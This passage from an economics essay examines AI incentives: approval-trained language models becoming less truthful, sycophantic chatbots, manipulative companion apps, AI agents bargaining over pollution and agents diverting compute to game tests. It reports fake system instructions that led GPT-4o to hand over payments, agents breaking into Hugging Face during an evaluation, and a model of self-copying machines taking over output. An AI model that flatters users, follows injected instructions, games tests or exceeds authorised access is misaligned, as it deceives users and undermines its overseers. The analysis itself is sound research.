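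The averages probably overstate the harm. Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part, and those who refused seem to like the platforms more. Even so, 39% of the Instagram users who refused would have preferred a world without Instagram, compared with 57% of those who took part. College students may also fear missing out more than older adults do.

The study measures only users' losses, which are one part of social value. Facebook earned about $68 per user in the United States and Canada in the last quarter of 2023, or around $21 every four weeks. If Instagram earns at least half as much, its revenue exceeds the average user's $6 loss. But some of that revenue comes from ads that only move customers from one firm to another, which adds little for society. The evidence that users would be better off without Instagram is therefore stronger than the evidence that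 society would be.

### Who would profit from setting users free?

The optimistic argument implies that if students would pay to leave together, a business will offer them a way to do so. Some of the researchers have tried this by founding Nomo, which works with retailers and other businesses to encourage groups of people to spend time away from social media together. These researchers therefore have a financial interest in their own findings. Bursztyn and colleagues call it an open question whether many people will use such services.

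The middle row of the table suggests why they might not. After hearing that other students would be asked to leave, the average user still wanted to be paid $39 to leave. Some of the other students would presumably have stayed, but the answer implies that many people would like everyone else to leave while they keep their own accounts. A company that organises a mass departure would have to stop its customers from returning.

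A tax on use would be a less precise fix here than the carbon charge was for the battery, because each person who leaves makes being off the platform easier for non-users but makes the platform duller for friends who stay. The researchers think some tax would still have helped the students in their sample, but they put more emphasis on restricting features that penalize people for staying away.

Platforms have commercial reasons to look beyond today's clicks. Facebook's data scientists reported in 2022 that sending some users far fewer notifications reduced their visits at first, but that after about a year they were more satisfied and used the app more. Google found that showing too many poor ads taught people to ignore all ads, and it halved the number of ads on mobile searches because it expected to earn more in the long run. A firm that judges changes by their results after a year will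 avoid some of the harm that a firm optimising for this week's engagement would do.

This kind of patience helps with moreish content, because users who feel cheated of their time eventually leave. It does little about the trap, because a student who wishes TikTok didn't exist still has a good reason to open it every day. With better long-run prediction, the firm might even learn which features make it hardest to leave.

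### Language models trained to please an audience

Ranking software can only choose among existing posts, but a language model can write new ones, and its owner can train it on whichever posts do best. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, this way on three tasks: writing sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from the biographies of congressional candidates, and social media posts from news articles. They instructed the models to stay truthful.

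For each item, a model wrote two versions of a message. GPT-4o mini simulated twenty people with different life stories. Each simulated person commented on both versions and chose one. The researchers then trained the model to produce more text like the winning version. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments. Another model, GPT-4o, compared each message with its source and flagged false claims.

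The table gives the results of the second method. An untrained copy of the same model would win 50% of contests against itself.

| Task | Model | Contests won against the untrained model | Messages flagged as false or misleading, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
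| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Qwen's posts about the news are the best evidence for the effect. Qwen gained more popularity than any other model in the table, and its rate of false posts nearly tripled. One article reported that a bombing had killed at least 78 people, but the trained model wrote that it had killed 80. Llama's posts also became more popular, but fewer of them were false, so posts can gain popularity without becoming less accurate.

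The sales results are weaker evidence than the paper's percentages make them seem. El and Zou tested 1,024 products, so Qwen's 40% rise in misleading pitches is an increase from 9 products to about 13. The abstract also reports a 6.3% gain in sales alongside a 14% rise in deception, but the two figures come from different training methods.

The researchers repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, income and similar facts instead of life stories. Misleading sales pitches and populist rhetoric increased again, by 18% and 19% on average. False claims in elections did not increase on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. Some of the original effects may therefore depend on the tastes of one simulated audience.

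El and Zou also showed real people pairs of pitches from the trained and untrained Llama models. People preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), almost exactly as the simulation had predicted, so the gain in persuasion was real. But neither the simulated customers nor the real ones received the product, so the experiment leaves out the penalties for dishonesty. A buyer who orders a silicone phone case and gets a plastic one can return it, leave a bad review or complain to a regulator, and a seller who expects this has a reason to be honest. These penalties are much weaker for a false post about the news, because readers seldom find out that it was wrong, and by then the writer has usually already gained their attention.

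### Chatbots that people come back to

Training for users' approval can also distort a chatbot's replies. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o whose training gave more weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model began to flatter people and praise bad ideas. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, although it had done well in the company's tests with users.

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2026), Myra Cheng and colleagues found that, across 11 models, chatbots endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when the user had deceived or harmed somebody. In experiments with more than 1,600 participants, people who discussed a personal quarrel with a flattering chatbot became surer that they were right and less willing to make up. They also rated its answers higher and were more willing to use it again.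 A firm that chose between two versions by ratings or return visits would choose the flattering one, and part of the harm would fall on the other person in the quarrel, who never used the chatbot.

Companion apps, which sell simulated friendship, go further. Julian De Freitas and colleagues found in 2025 that several popular ones often responded to a user's goodbye by trying to make them feel guilty or hinting that they would miss something. In experiments, such replies made people send up to 14 times as many messages after saying goodbye, mostly out of curiosity or annoyance. The replies also made people more likely to say they would stop using the app, as in the "cold turkey" response.

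How hard a firm pursues engagement should depend on how it makes money. When a subscriber pays a flat monthly fee, each extra conversation adds to the firm's computing costs, so the firm wants her to renew but gains nothing from keeping her talking. An advertiser, however, pays for each extra opportunity to reach her. In January 2026, OpenAI announced it would test advertisements in ChatGPT for people on its free and cheapest plans. It also said it does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. Keeping to that policy will cost it more revenue once some of its income depends on how long people stay.

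## AI agents that bargain over harms to third parties

A carbon charge makes a firm take account of harm to outsiders, but it needs a government that can estimate the harm and is willing to charge for it. Some economists and technologists suggest that AI agents could instead negotiate directly between the people who cause a harm and the people who suffer it.

Suppose a factory earns $100 from a production run whose smoke costs each of 1,000 residents $0.20. The smoke does $200 of harm in total, so stopping the run would bring society a net gain of $100. If the law allows the smoke, the residents could pay the factory to stop. It would accept anything over $100, and they would pay up to $200.

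If each negotiation costs $1 in time and paperwork, nobody will negotiate, because a resident would spend $1 to avoid a loss of $0.20. If software cuts the cost to $0.01, the whole deal costs $10 to arrange, and society gains $90.

### Coase's argument

*The Problem of Social Cost* (Coase, 1960) points out that preventing harm to one party harms the other. Smoke from a factory hurts the residents, but banning the smoke hurts the factory, so someone has to decide which harm to allow.

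Coase's main example is a rancher whose cattle stray onto a farmer's land, where a third steer would destroy another $3 of crops. If the law makes the rancher pay for damage, the third steer costs him $3. If it doesn't, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to keep only two, so he gives up $3 by keeping the third. Either way, the third steer has to earn him at least $3 to be worth keeping, so the herd ends up the same size. Coase concluded that if the law clearly defines who holds the right, and bargaining costs nothing, the parties will agree on whatever produces the most value, whoever holds the right. Economists later named this the Coase theorem.

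In the factory example, the parties need to bargain only when the law gives the right to the side that values it less. The table adds a second case, in which the production run earns $300 and is worth allowing.

| Factory's gain | Best outcome | If the factory has a right to smoke | If the residents have a right to clean air |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | Stop | Residents must pay it to stop | It stops without a deal |
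| $300 | Run | It runs without a deal | It must buy 1,000 permissions |

Coase called costless bargaining "a very unrealistic assumption". People have to find each other, negotiate, write a contract and check that everyone keeps to it, and these transaction costs prevent many deals. He discussed government regulation as an alternative to bargaining when smoke affects "a vast number of people".

### Agents that make bargaining cheap

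Krier argues in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* that AI could remove most of these costs. He leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He imagines that everyone has an agent that knows their preferences and bargains for them all day. If your child has asthma, your agent posts a high price for diesel trucks that want to use your street. A delivery firm's agent compares that price with the cost of a detour, and pays or takes the other route. In another example, the agents of 10,000 residents form a coalition within a nanosecond and name a joint price for accepting a factory's extra emissions.

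The idea has some official support in Britain. In a programme thesis for the research agency ARIA, Obadia (2026) claims that AI is already collapsing "Coasean transaction costs".

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) gives a smaller example. Two people's AI assistants try to book the same holiday accommodation for the same date. One gives way in return for money, which it can spend on something its owner wants more. The paper calls such negotiation "high-frequency", by analogy with high-frequency trading, and warns that a crash among the agents could spread to the human economy.

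In *The Coasean Singularity*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues write mostly about ordinary trade, and draw on an earlier essay in which Coase explained why firms exist. They expect agents to search, negotiate and write contracts at very low cost, but they also expect new problems. When applying for a job takes no effort, employers receive more applications than they can read. If the factory pays every resident for permission to emit smoke, someone will use an agent to register residents who don't exist, so low-cost bargaining needs a reliable way to prove who is a real person.

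### Can today's agents bargain?

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a study mostly by Microsoft researchers, tested AI agents on both sides of a sale in a simulated market. In the larger version, agents for 100 customers dealt with agents for 300 businesses. For example, a customer might want flautas from a restaurant with live music, and her agent had to find the cheapest restaurant that offered both. If the order met all her requirements, she gained twice the average price of the items, minus what she paid.

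GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result when the market gave each agent the three best matches, but agents did worse when they had to write their own searches. Raising the number of search results from 3 to 100 also reduced customers' total gains by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.

The agents also accepted the first proposal they received in 60% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the market, and almost never the third, so a business gained far more by answering quickly than by offering a better deal. Some models were easy to manipulate. When a restaurant put fake system instructions in its description, GPT-4o often sent it all the payments, although Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly every trick.

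An agent that accepts the first tolerable offer might agree to pay the factory $0.19 when $0.11 would have been enough. The factory would still stop, but the residents would keep hardly any of the gain.

A trial with real goods found that the quality of the agent matters. In *Project Deal* (2026), 69 Anthropic employees let Claude models buy and sell their belongings for them in December 2025. Each person told Claude in an interview what they wanted and received a $100 budget. The agents then haggled without consulting anyone and struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

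Anthropic also ran parallel versions of the market in which some people got Claude Opus 4.5 and others the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more on average and paid $2.45 less when buying, in a market where the median price was $12. Opus sold one person's broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. People didn't notice the difference, rating the fairness of Opus's deals at 4.05 and Haiku's at 4.06 on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Residents with weaker agents could therefore overpay a factory with a stronger one without noticing.

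Two other papers test agents in harder negotiations. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) found that self-interested LLM agents bargained poorly in asymmetric settings, which presumably include one factory bargaining with 1,000 residents. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) compares how agents bargain over supply contracts with the theoretically optimal strategy. It notes that firms could use such agents to negotiate with suppliers too small to be worth a human negotiator's time, which would multiply the agents' systematic errors as well as the gains.

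The Microsoft and Anthropic trials tested trades between two parties and included no one like the residents, who are harmed by a transaction they have no part in. The trials used no models newer than 2025, and later models may already search more widely and wait for a second offer. But some obstacles to Coase's bargain would remain even if every agent negotiated perfectly.

### Letting the neighbours pay

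If the factory has the right to smoke, the residents have to raise $100 between them. Clean air is a public good, like the flood barrier, so each resident would like the others to pay.

Suppose the residents who join the deal split the $100 equally. If 500 join, each pays $0.20, the same amount the smoke costs her, so the deal needs at least 501 members for them to gain. One resident's choice changes the result only if exactly 500 others have joined, in which case she gains 0.04 cents by joining. In every other case she does at least as well by staying out. Avinash Dixit and Mancur Olson showed in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?* (2000) that such a large group is likely to fail even if bargaining is free. A better AI agent won't help, because an agent loyal to its owner would also stay out.

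The same problem can affect firms. In *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), each firm that replaces workers with AI reduces those workers' spending, and other firms bear most of the lost sales. All the firms might gain by agreeing to automate less, but the paper argues that they couldn't sustain an agreement that included everyone.

One remedy is a contract that takes effect only if everybody signs it. In 1998, Alexander Tabarrok proposed an improved version, the dominant assurance contract, in which the organiser pays the signers if the deal fails. For example, an organiser might ask each of 1,000 residents to pay $0.12 if all of them sign, and promise each signer a $0.01 bonus if anyone doesn't.

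| | All the others sign | Somebody else refuses |
|---|---|---|
| She signs | Gains $0.08 | Gains $0.01 |
| She refuses | Gains nothing | Gains nothing |

Every resident does better by signing, whatever she expects the others to do. The organiser collects $120, pays the factory $105, spends $10 on negotiation and keeps $5. This is the strongest case for optimism, because a profit-seeking program would earn money by ending the smoke.

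AI agents would help here by making it cheap to contact 1,000 people. They can also make residents believe the organiser's threat to cancel the deal unless everyone signs. If 999 people sign, the organiser would profit by going ahead anyway, so a resident who expects that will refuse to sign. A contract that software enforces automatically stops the organiser from going ahead without every signature.

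### Losses that only the residents know

The assurance contract works because everyone knows that each resident loses $0.20. In a real town, a few people would barely notice the smoke, and the deal would fail if even one resident lost less than $0.12 and so refused to sign.

Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite showed in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (1983) how private knowledge obstructs a bargain even between two people. Suppose the factory has one neighbour. The factory's gain from running and the neighbour's loss from the smoke are each equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $100, and each side knows only its own figure. The neighbour has a reason to understate her loss to pay less, and the factory has a reason to overstate its gain to be paid more.

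One rule makes both the factory and the person it harms honest, because neither can get a better price by lying. If her stated loss exceeds the factory's stated gain, the factory stops, she pays the amount it stated, and it receives the amount she stated. But if she says $80 and the factory says $50, she pays $50 and the factory receives $80, so somebody else has to supply the missing $30.

Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no procedure avoids this problem when the two values are private, independent and drawn from continuous ranges that overlap, so that nobody can be sure beforehand that a deal is worth making. Any procedure that guarantees a deal exactly when it is worthwhile must use outside money or leave someone expecting to lose by taking part. In the example, the best voluntary procedure without a subsidy stops the factory only if the neighbour's loss exceeds the factory's gain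 by at least $25, so it misses about 16% of the possible benefit.

The theorem already assumes that both sides calculate perfectly, so better bargainers don't weaken it. More patient bargainers don't weaken it either. Shahidi and colleagues note that an agent can negotiate for months because its time costs almost nothing. But in *Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, each side learns what the other wants through delay, and the parties reveal their information more slowly when they lose little by waiting.

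Better measurement would help more. Air sensors could measure how much smoke reaches each house, and audited accounts could show what the factory earns, but neither would show how much a resident minds the smell.

The problem gets much worse with many people. Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, studied yes-or-no decisions that require everyone's agreement, where each person's value is private and independent of the others'. They proved under very mild conditions that the chance of an efficient "yes" falls towards zero as the number of people grows. In one of their examples, the group almost never reaches "yes" even though everybody knows it is the right answer.

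To see why, suppose half of the 1,000 residents lose $0.02 each from the smoke and half lose $0.38, for the same $200 total. No resident will agree to pay more than she loses. Those who lose $0.38 can claim to lose $0.02, because one claim among 1,000 hardly affects whether the factory stops. So the group can't charge anyone much more than $0.02, and it raises about $20 of the $100 it needs.

Easy negotiation makes large bargains practical, but these are the bargains in which people have the most to gain from hiding what they know.

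### Clubs, taxes and compulsory schemes

Krier proposes a bargaining club to deal with people who name absurd prices. Each member privately enters the least she would accept, the software turns the entries into one take-it-or-leave-it offer, and everyone receives the same payment. He argues that inflating her figure is pointless for a member, since it doesn't raise her payment and may prevent the deal.

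When the factory earns $300 and has to buy permission, that is nearly true, because one resident among 1,000 seldom sets the price. But a common price has to be high enough for the most reluctant member. If 999 people would accept $0.20 and the parent of a child with asthma wants $1, the factory must pay everyone $1. The total is $1,000, so the production run doesn't happen, even though it would earn more than the $200.80 the residents need in total. The club could instead pay each member the amount she asks for, but then members would again gain by overstating it.

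Krier's second answer is a fee on high claims, modelled on a tax that the economist Arnold Harberger proposed. At a rate of 10%, a resident who demands $5 would owe $0.50, which gives her a reason to claim less. But the fee also applies to honest claims, so the parent of the child with asthma would pay more than her neighbours to keep the same air. Krier would also make a group that blocks a project compensate the people who would have gained from it.

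These charges work only if residents can't opt out. If a government can require people to take part, several known schemes reach the efficient decision. In one, which Edward Clarke described in 1971, everyone states how much they would gain or lose from a proposal, and it goes ahead if the total gains exceed the total losses. A person pays only if her statement changed the result, and she pays the net loss that the change causes everyone else.

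If the factory gains $100 by running and the residents report losses totaling $200, the factory has to stop. Leaving out any one resident would still leave $199.80 in losses, so no single resident changes the result and none of them pays. If the factory claims a gain of $250, it can keep running, but it owes the treasury $200 for the harm, which is $100 more than it really gains. It does better by telling the truth and stopping. But it then loses its $100 gain without compensation, so it would never have joined the scheme voluntarily.

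Easy communication between agents threatens this scheme, because the instant coalition that gives Krier's residents their bargaining power would also let them cheat. Suppose the factory would gain $300 from the run, more than the residents would really lose, so the run should go ahead. If all 1,000 residents' agents agree to claim a loss of $1 each, the claims total $1,000 and the factory has to stop. The residents pay nothing, because no single claim changes the result.

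### Smoke made for payment

A firm can also create a harm to get paid for ending it. Coase accepted that a rancher might enlarge his herd so that the farmer would pay him more to shrink it. He considered such manoeuvres preliminary to the agreement and thought they did not affect the long-run result.

AI agents that bargain over harms can still waste money. Suppose a company with a right to smoke spends $50 on a chimney that produces nothing useful and would do $200 of harm. The residents pay the company $150 not to use it and spend $10 on negotiation. The company earns $100, the residents lose $160, and society is $60 worse off. If negotiation had cost $1, the company could never have collected the money, so it wouldn't have built the chimney.

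Something similar has happened in carbon markets. Russian chemical plants earned credits for destroying waste greenhouse gases. Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss reported in 2015 that the plants produced much more of these gases once they could also earn credits for destroying the extra.

Giving the residents a right to clean air would make the chimney worthless. But people could then move next to a useful factory just to sell it permission to pollute.

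### Who holds the right, and who can pay

Someone has to assign property rights before bargaining starts, whether the parties are people or software. *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) describes research on pairs of agents that learn by trial and error. Without property rights, the agents may be unable to reach the best joint outcome, but suitable payments between them make it possible.

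Who gets the right determines who becomes richer. When the factory earns $100 and bargaining is free, it stops under either rule. But the residents pay nothing if they hold the right, and at least $100 if the factory holds it.

Who holds the right can also determine whether the factory stops. Suppose the residents are poor. They wouldn't sell their clean air for less than $0.20 each, but they can afford to spend only $0.05 each on it. The factory stops if the residents hold the right, but it keeps running if the factory holds it, because the residents can raise only $50.

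Krier accepts that wealth affects the result and calls the initial allocation of rights a constitutional choice. He would start from the rights courts have already established and let democratic politics change them. For some questions, such as the character of a neighbourhood, he would give everyone an equal vote instead of letting them bid. He also suggests that governments give poorer people vouchers for a good agent. A voucher would help a resident who can't afford an agent, but she would still need her share of the $100. Krier also mentions giving everyone credits to spend as they like, which could cover her share if they were generous enough.

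He would exclude some harms from the bargaining. The state would still enforce contracts, and it would ban actions that no price could make acceptable, such as releasing a pathogen.

### People not yet born

Suppose the smoke also leaves lead in the soil, which will do $300 of harm to the people who live there in 80 years. They can't instruct an agent, so a bargain between the factory and today's residents leaves the $300 out.

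House prices help a little. An owner who expects buyers to test the soil will ask the factory for more money, because contamination will lower her sale price. This works only for damage that buyers can detect and that stays in one place, so it doesn't work for carbon dioxide.

A government could appoint an agent for future residents and give it the right to refuse a deal. Wales has had a commissioner for future generations since 2016, although the commissioner can only advise public bodies and review their decisions. But people alive today would have to tell the agent how much a loss in 80 years should count. In the case where the factory earns $300 and buys permission from everyone, the deal creates a gain of $90. If the agent discounts the future by 5% a year, it will value the $300 of harm at about $6 and let the deal go ahead. At 1% a year, it will value the same harm at about $135 and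 refuse the deal.

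## Whether prices restrain AI agents with goals of their own

The programs that raised rents or ranked angry posts made money for their owners and harmed other people. An AI agent can also work against its owner. For example, an agent assigned to write software for a company might produce code that passes the company's tests without doing the job. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, compare training an agent to writing a contract, which can never cover every situation. Nobody can therefore be sure what a trained agent is optimising.

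An optimist could reply that markets should discourage agents from wasting effort, because wasted effort costs money. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) examines this idea with a model of a whole economy. Pinter is an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks.

### An agent with two goals

Each firm in the model owns a fixed amount of computing capacity, A, and hands it to an AI agent. The agent uses an amount a for useful work and diverts the rest, b, to an unauthorised task such as gaming a test. The firm's owner then hires workers to complement the useful work. He knows the agent's goals but can't control how it uses the capacity.

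Diversion also endangers other firms. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scoring worked. Pinter represents such dangers as a common loss that destroys part of the economy's output, with probability

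q = 1 − e^(−ξX)

where X is the total capacity that all agents divert, and ξ measures how strongly diversion raises the risk. If the loss happens, people keep a fraction ρ of their income. The share they expect to keep on average is

m = 1 − (1 − ρ)q

A 10% chance of losing half of all income, for instance, gives an m of 0.95.

The agent chooses b to maximise

m × Π + ψ log(1 + b/b₀)

Here Π is the firm's profit before any common loss. The agent might value profit because the firm's revenue pays for the agent's computing. The second term is the proxy score, which is the agent's reward from the unauthorised task. The weight ψ sets the size of this reward, and b₀ sets how quickly further diversion becomes less rewarding.

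The agent diverts capacity until the last unit adds as much to its proxy score as it costs in expected profit:

m × Π_a = ψ / (b₀ + b)

Π_a is the marginal profit, meaning the extra profit from one more unit of useful work.

Suppose the marginal profit is 2, ψ is 10 and b₀ is 1. If people keep all their income, the agent diverts 4.0 units, because 10 / (1 + 4) equals the marginal profit of 2. If they expect to keep 95%, the marginal profit is multiplied by 0.95, which gives 1.9, and diversion rises to about 4.26. This calculation holds wages and prices fixed and treats the marginal profit as constant.

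An agent with a bad goal may never act on it. If ψ were 1.5, even the first unit of diversion would add only 1.5 to the proxy score and cost 2 in profit, so the agent would do only useful work. But prices can restrain an agent in this model only if its objective includes profit, and otherwise it would divert everything, whatever the prices.

### Scarcity against risk

The marginal profit rises when agents everywhere divert more, because useful AI work becomes scarce. Firms also need fewer workers to go with it, so wages fall, which raises the marginal profit further. With the parameters of Pinter's main example, halving useful work in every firm would reduce output and wages by 13% but raise the marginal profit by 74%. If wages didn't change, it would rise by only 59%. Total profit falls, but the agent responds to what one more unit of useful work would earn.

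Risk has the opposite effect. More diversion makes the common loss more likely, which lowers the expected return to useful work. That risk does not reduce the proxy score, because an agent gets credit for passing a test today even if a disaster later wipes out the firm's income.

| Marginal profit | Share of income people expect to keep | Capacity diverted |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 100% | 4.0 |
| 2.0 | 95% | 4.26 |
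| 2.2 | 95% | 3.78 |

In the last row, scarcity has raised the marginal profit by 10%, which more than offsets the risk. A rise of about 5% would have just offset it.

The risk effect depends on the loss leaving the proxy score intact. If the loss reduced the agent's two rewards in the same proportion, it would not change the balance between them. Diversion would still endanger everyone, but that danger would no longer lead the agent to divert more.

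Automation can strengthen the restraint by making useful AI work more valuable to begin with. It also has an opposing effect, because at a given level of diversion, lower wages matter less when AI does more of the work. In another of Pinter's examples, cutting the share of tasks that need people from 65% to 55% reduces diversion from 11.4% of capacity to 6.6%. Workers are still worse off, because their wages fall by 11%.

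### Two outcomes from the same economy

When the risk effect is strong enough, the same economy can settle at either light or heavy diversion, because agents' expectations can be self-fulfilling. If agents expect little diversion, they expect firms to keep most of their income, so they find useful work worthwhile and divert little. If they expect a lot, they see little point in useful work and divert heavily.

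Pinter gives a condition that rules this out:

ξ(1 − ρ)(A + b₀) / (4(1 − γ)) < 1

where γ is the percentage by which output rises when useful AI work rises by 1%. An economy that fails the condition may still have only one outcome. In his main example, the left side is about 1.7, and the possible outcomes depend on the weight ψ.

| Weight on the proxy score, ψ | Outcomes that can last |
|---|---|
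| Below about 0.0167 | No diversion |
| 0.0167 to 0.020 | No diversion, or heavy diversion |
| 0.020 to 0.0272 | Light diversion, or heavy diversion |
| Above about 0.0272 | Heavy diversion |

At a weight of 0.023, agents divert either 3% of capacity or 87%. A third solution, at 35%, is unstable because a small change in agents' expectations would move them away from it. If they divert 87%, the common loss is almost certain and people expect to keep about 2% of what the economy produces.

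The example is deliberately extreme. The common loss destroys 99% of output, and diverting just 3% of capacity creates a 14% chance of that loss. Pinter doesn't model how an economy would move from one outcome to the other, but the table suggests that heavy diversion could be hard to undo. Heavy diversion becomes unavoidable only when ψ exceeds 0.0272, but an economy already in that outcome might have to reduce ψ below 0.0167 to be sure of leaving it.

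### Too much AI, or too little

Pinter next lets owners decide how much capacity to install. With a single industry, they install too much if agents divert some capacity and the risk effect isn't strong enough to make the outcome unstable. This is partly because more capacity means more diversion and a greater risk to everyone, which no single owner takes into account, as with the coal-charged battery. The greater risk also encourages other firms' agents to divert more.

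The remaining reason is that each owner who adds capacity assumes wages will stay the same. When all owners add capacity, they compete for the same workers and wages rise. Higher wages only move income from owners to workers, but they make useful AI work less profitable, so agents divert more of the new capacity than the owners expected. In Pinter's illustration, firms install 1 unit of capacity when about 0.86 would be best.

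With two industries, owners can install too little AI. If one industry makes devices and another makes the software that runs on them, more AI in the device industry means more devices, which raises the price of software. Useful work then becomes more rewarding for the software firms' agents, so they divert less capacity. In Pinter's example, agents divert 61% of capacity in software and only 0.25% in devices, so there is far more diverted capacity to recover in software. An extra unit of device capacity lowers total diversion by about 0.02 units, while an extra unit of software capacity raises it by about 0.63.

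A government that wanted to tax AI capacity would need to know in which industries the tax would raise welfare. In this example, a small charge on software capacity raises welfare, but a small charge on device capacity lowers it. The carbon charge on the battery was easier to get right because it applied directly to the harm, whereas a charge on capacity applies to both useful work and diversion.

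Pinter varied the agents' rewards in 27 ways. Expanding the device industry raised welfare in 25 of them, and a small equal charge on both industries raised it in all 27. The case for expansion disappears if buyers can easily substitute one product for the other, so it is plausible for devices and software, which are used together, but not for two brands of the same program.

### Paying to check the work

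Owners can also check what their agents do, for example with hidden tests that are harder to game. In the model, checking reduces ψ. Cutting ψ from 10 to 8 in the earlier calculation would reduce diversion from 4 to 3.

Owners may check too much. When every firm checks more, useful work expands, wages rise, and the marginal profit falls. If marginal profit fell from 2 to 1.9, diversion would be about 3.2 instead of 3, so each owner would get less benefit from the checking he paid for. Without a common risk, a small cut in checking by all firms would raise welfare. With a common risk, checking also protects other firms, and Pinter finds that either this benefit or the harm from lower marginal profit can be larger.

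The result is clearer when firms pay for extra checking by installing slightly less capacity. Diversion and risk fall, while useful output stays about the same at first because better control makes up for the lost capacity. A small shift of this kind raises welfare if it starts from the amounts that owners would choose for themselves.

Competition might also matter less if one supplier controlled the agents of many firms, as one company recommends rents to many landlords. A supplier that large would notice that diversion lowers its clients' wage bills, which makes diversion more attractive, but also that it endangers all its clients at once. Pinter shows that concentration can therefore increase or reduce diversion.

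### Numbers supplied by language models

Nobody has measured ψ or ξ for real agents, so Pinter asked four language models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash) to estimate them. Each gave three assessments of an imaginary population of 10,000 software firms over one year. They estimated how much capacity agents would divert if there were no common risk, how likely a common loss would be if agents diverted 10%, and how much income would survive it.

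The central answers imply a single outcome. Agents divert 1.0% to 6.6% of capacity, and the chance of a common loss is 0.1% to 1.3%. The risk effect adds at most 0.13 percentage points to diversion.

This is weak evidence that markets keep diversion low. The low figures were the models' own estimates, as Pinter acknowledges, and his equations added only the small increase due to risk. The twelve assessments are also closer to four separate estimates, one for each family of models. Claude's and GPT's estimates of diversion without common risk were all around 1% or 2%, while Gemini's and Grok's were between 4% and 6.5%. Models trained on much the same text may also share the same mistakes, and these models were estimating the misbehaviour of systems like themselves.

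Their pessimistic answers were much worse. The models also described 36 scenarios, two of which imply a common loss with a probability of about 68% or 83%. Pinter could produce an economy with both light and heavy diversion by combining values from within one model's stated ranges, although no model had proposed that combination. He suggests estimating the parameters from data on how much capacity agents divert and how they respond to prices. Hadfield and Koh cite research that casts doubt on whether language models have stable preferences. If they don't, even good data might not yield a fixed ψ.

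### Machines that copy themselves

Pinter's agents have fixed goals. In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, Ely and Szentes (2024) ask what happens if goals can change as AI systems reproduce. In their model, machines make consumer goods and new machines, and each new machine runs a copy of its maker's software. People can't edit the software, but they decide how much electricity each machine gets.

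Suppose a normal machine makes one replacement for itself and half a unit of consumer goods, which just pays for its electricity. A copying error then creates a version that makes 1.1 machines and 0.4 units of goods. If this version gets the same electricity as the others, its population grows 10% every generation, even if none of the machines have goals. Starting as one machine in 10,000, it would exceed one in 100 after 50 generations.

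Prices can stop the faulty version from spreading if buyers understand the software. Buyers can then refuse to pay for copies of it, so its owner earns only 0.4 units from the goods, which doesn't cover the electricity. The owner gives it less power, and it stops multiplying.

If buyers can't tell the versions apart, both sell at the same price and get the same power. Ely and Szentes prove that in the only stable outcome, machines then make nothing but machines and people consume nothing. They reach the same conclusion even when buyers can measure each machine's output with only a slight error.

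Suppose buyers can estimate to within 0.1 how many copies a machine made, and larger errors are steadily rarer up to that limit. A normal machine makes at most one copy, so its estimate never exceeds 1.1, and buyers can reject any machine with a higher estimate.

| Copies made by the faulty version | Chance that buyers detect it | Average number of copies that escape detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 0.5% | 1.005 |
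| 1.05 | 12.5% | 0.92 |

Buyers eliminate the greedier version, but the version that makes 1.01 copies of itself keeps spreading. More accurate measurement only reduces how large an error can be and still spread.

The proof requires measurement errors to become gradually rarer as they get larger. If every error up to 0.1 were equally likely, buyers would catch the 1.01 version 5% of the time. Only 0.96 copies would escape on average, so the version would die out. The theorem also doesn't establish how long the takeover would take, and it assumes that nobody rewrites the software. A developer who retrains and tests each generation interrupts the copying that the result depends on. The risk is greater where AI systems build their successors with little human involvement.

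### Agents that shop for people

In both models, prices fail to control what AI produces. Hadfield and Koh point out that AI agents can also distort prices when they buy things on people's behalf.

Suppose a million households each want two bags of coffee a month. If half of their agents mistakenly buy three bags and the other half buy one, every household gets the wrong amount, but total demand is still two million bags and the price is still correct. If all the agents buy three, demand rises by half, and the higher price leads farmers to grow coffee that nobody wants. Hayek's tin users could rely on the price because it reflected what other people needed, whereas this coffee price would reflect a flaw in the agents' software.

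Hadfield and Koh give two conditions under which buyers' mistakes don't distort prices. Each buyer must be too small to affect the price, and the mistakes must be independent and average to zero. Agents that run on a few popular models could easily fail the second condition. In the Magentic Marketplace trial, for example, agents from several companies all strongly tended to accept the first offer.

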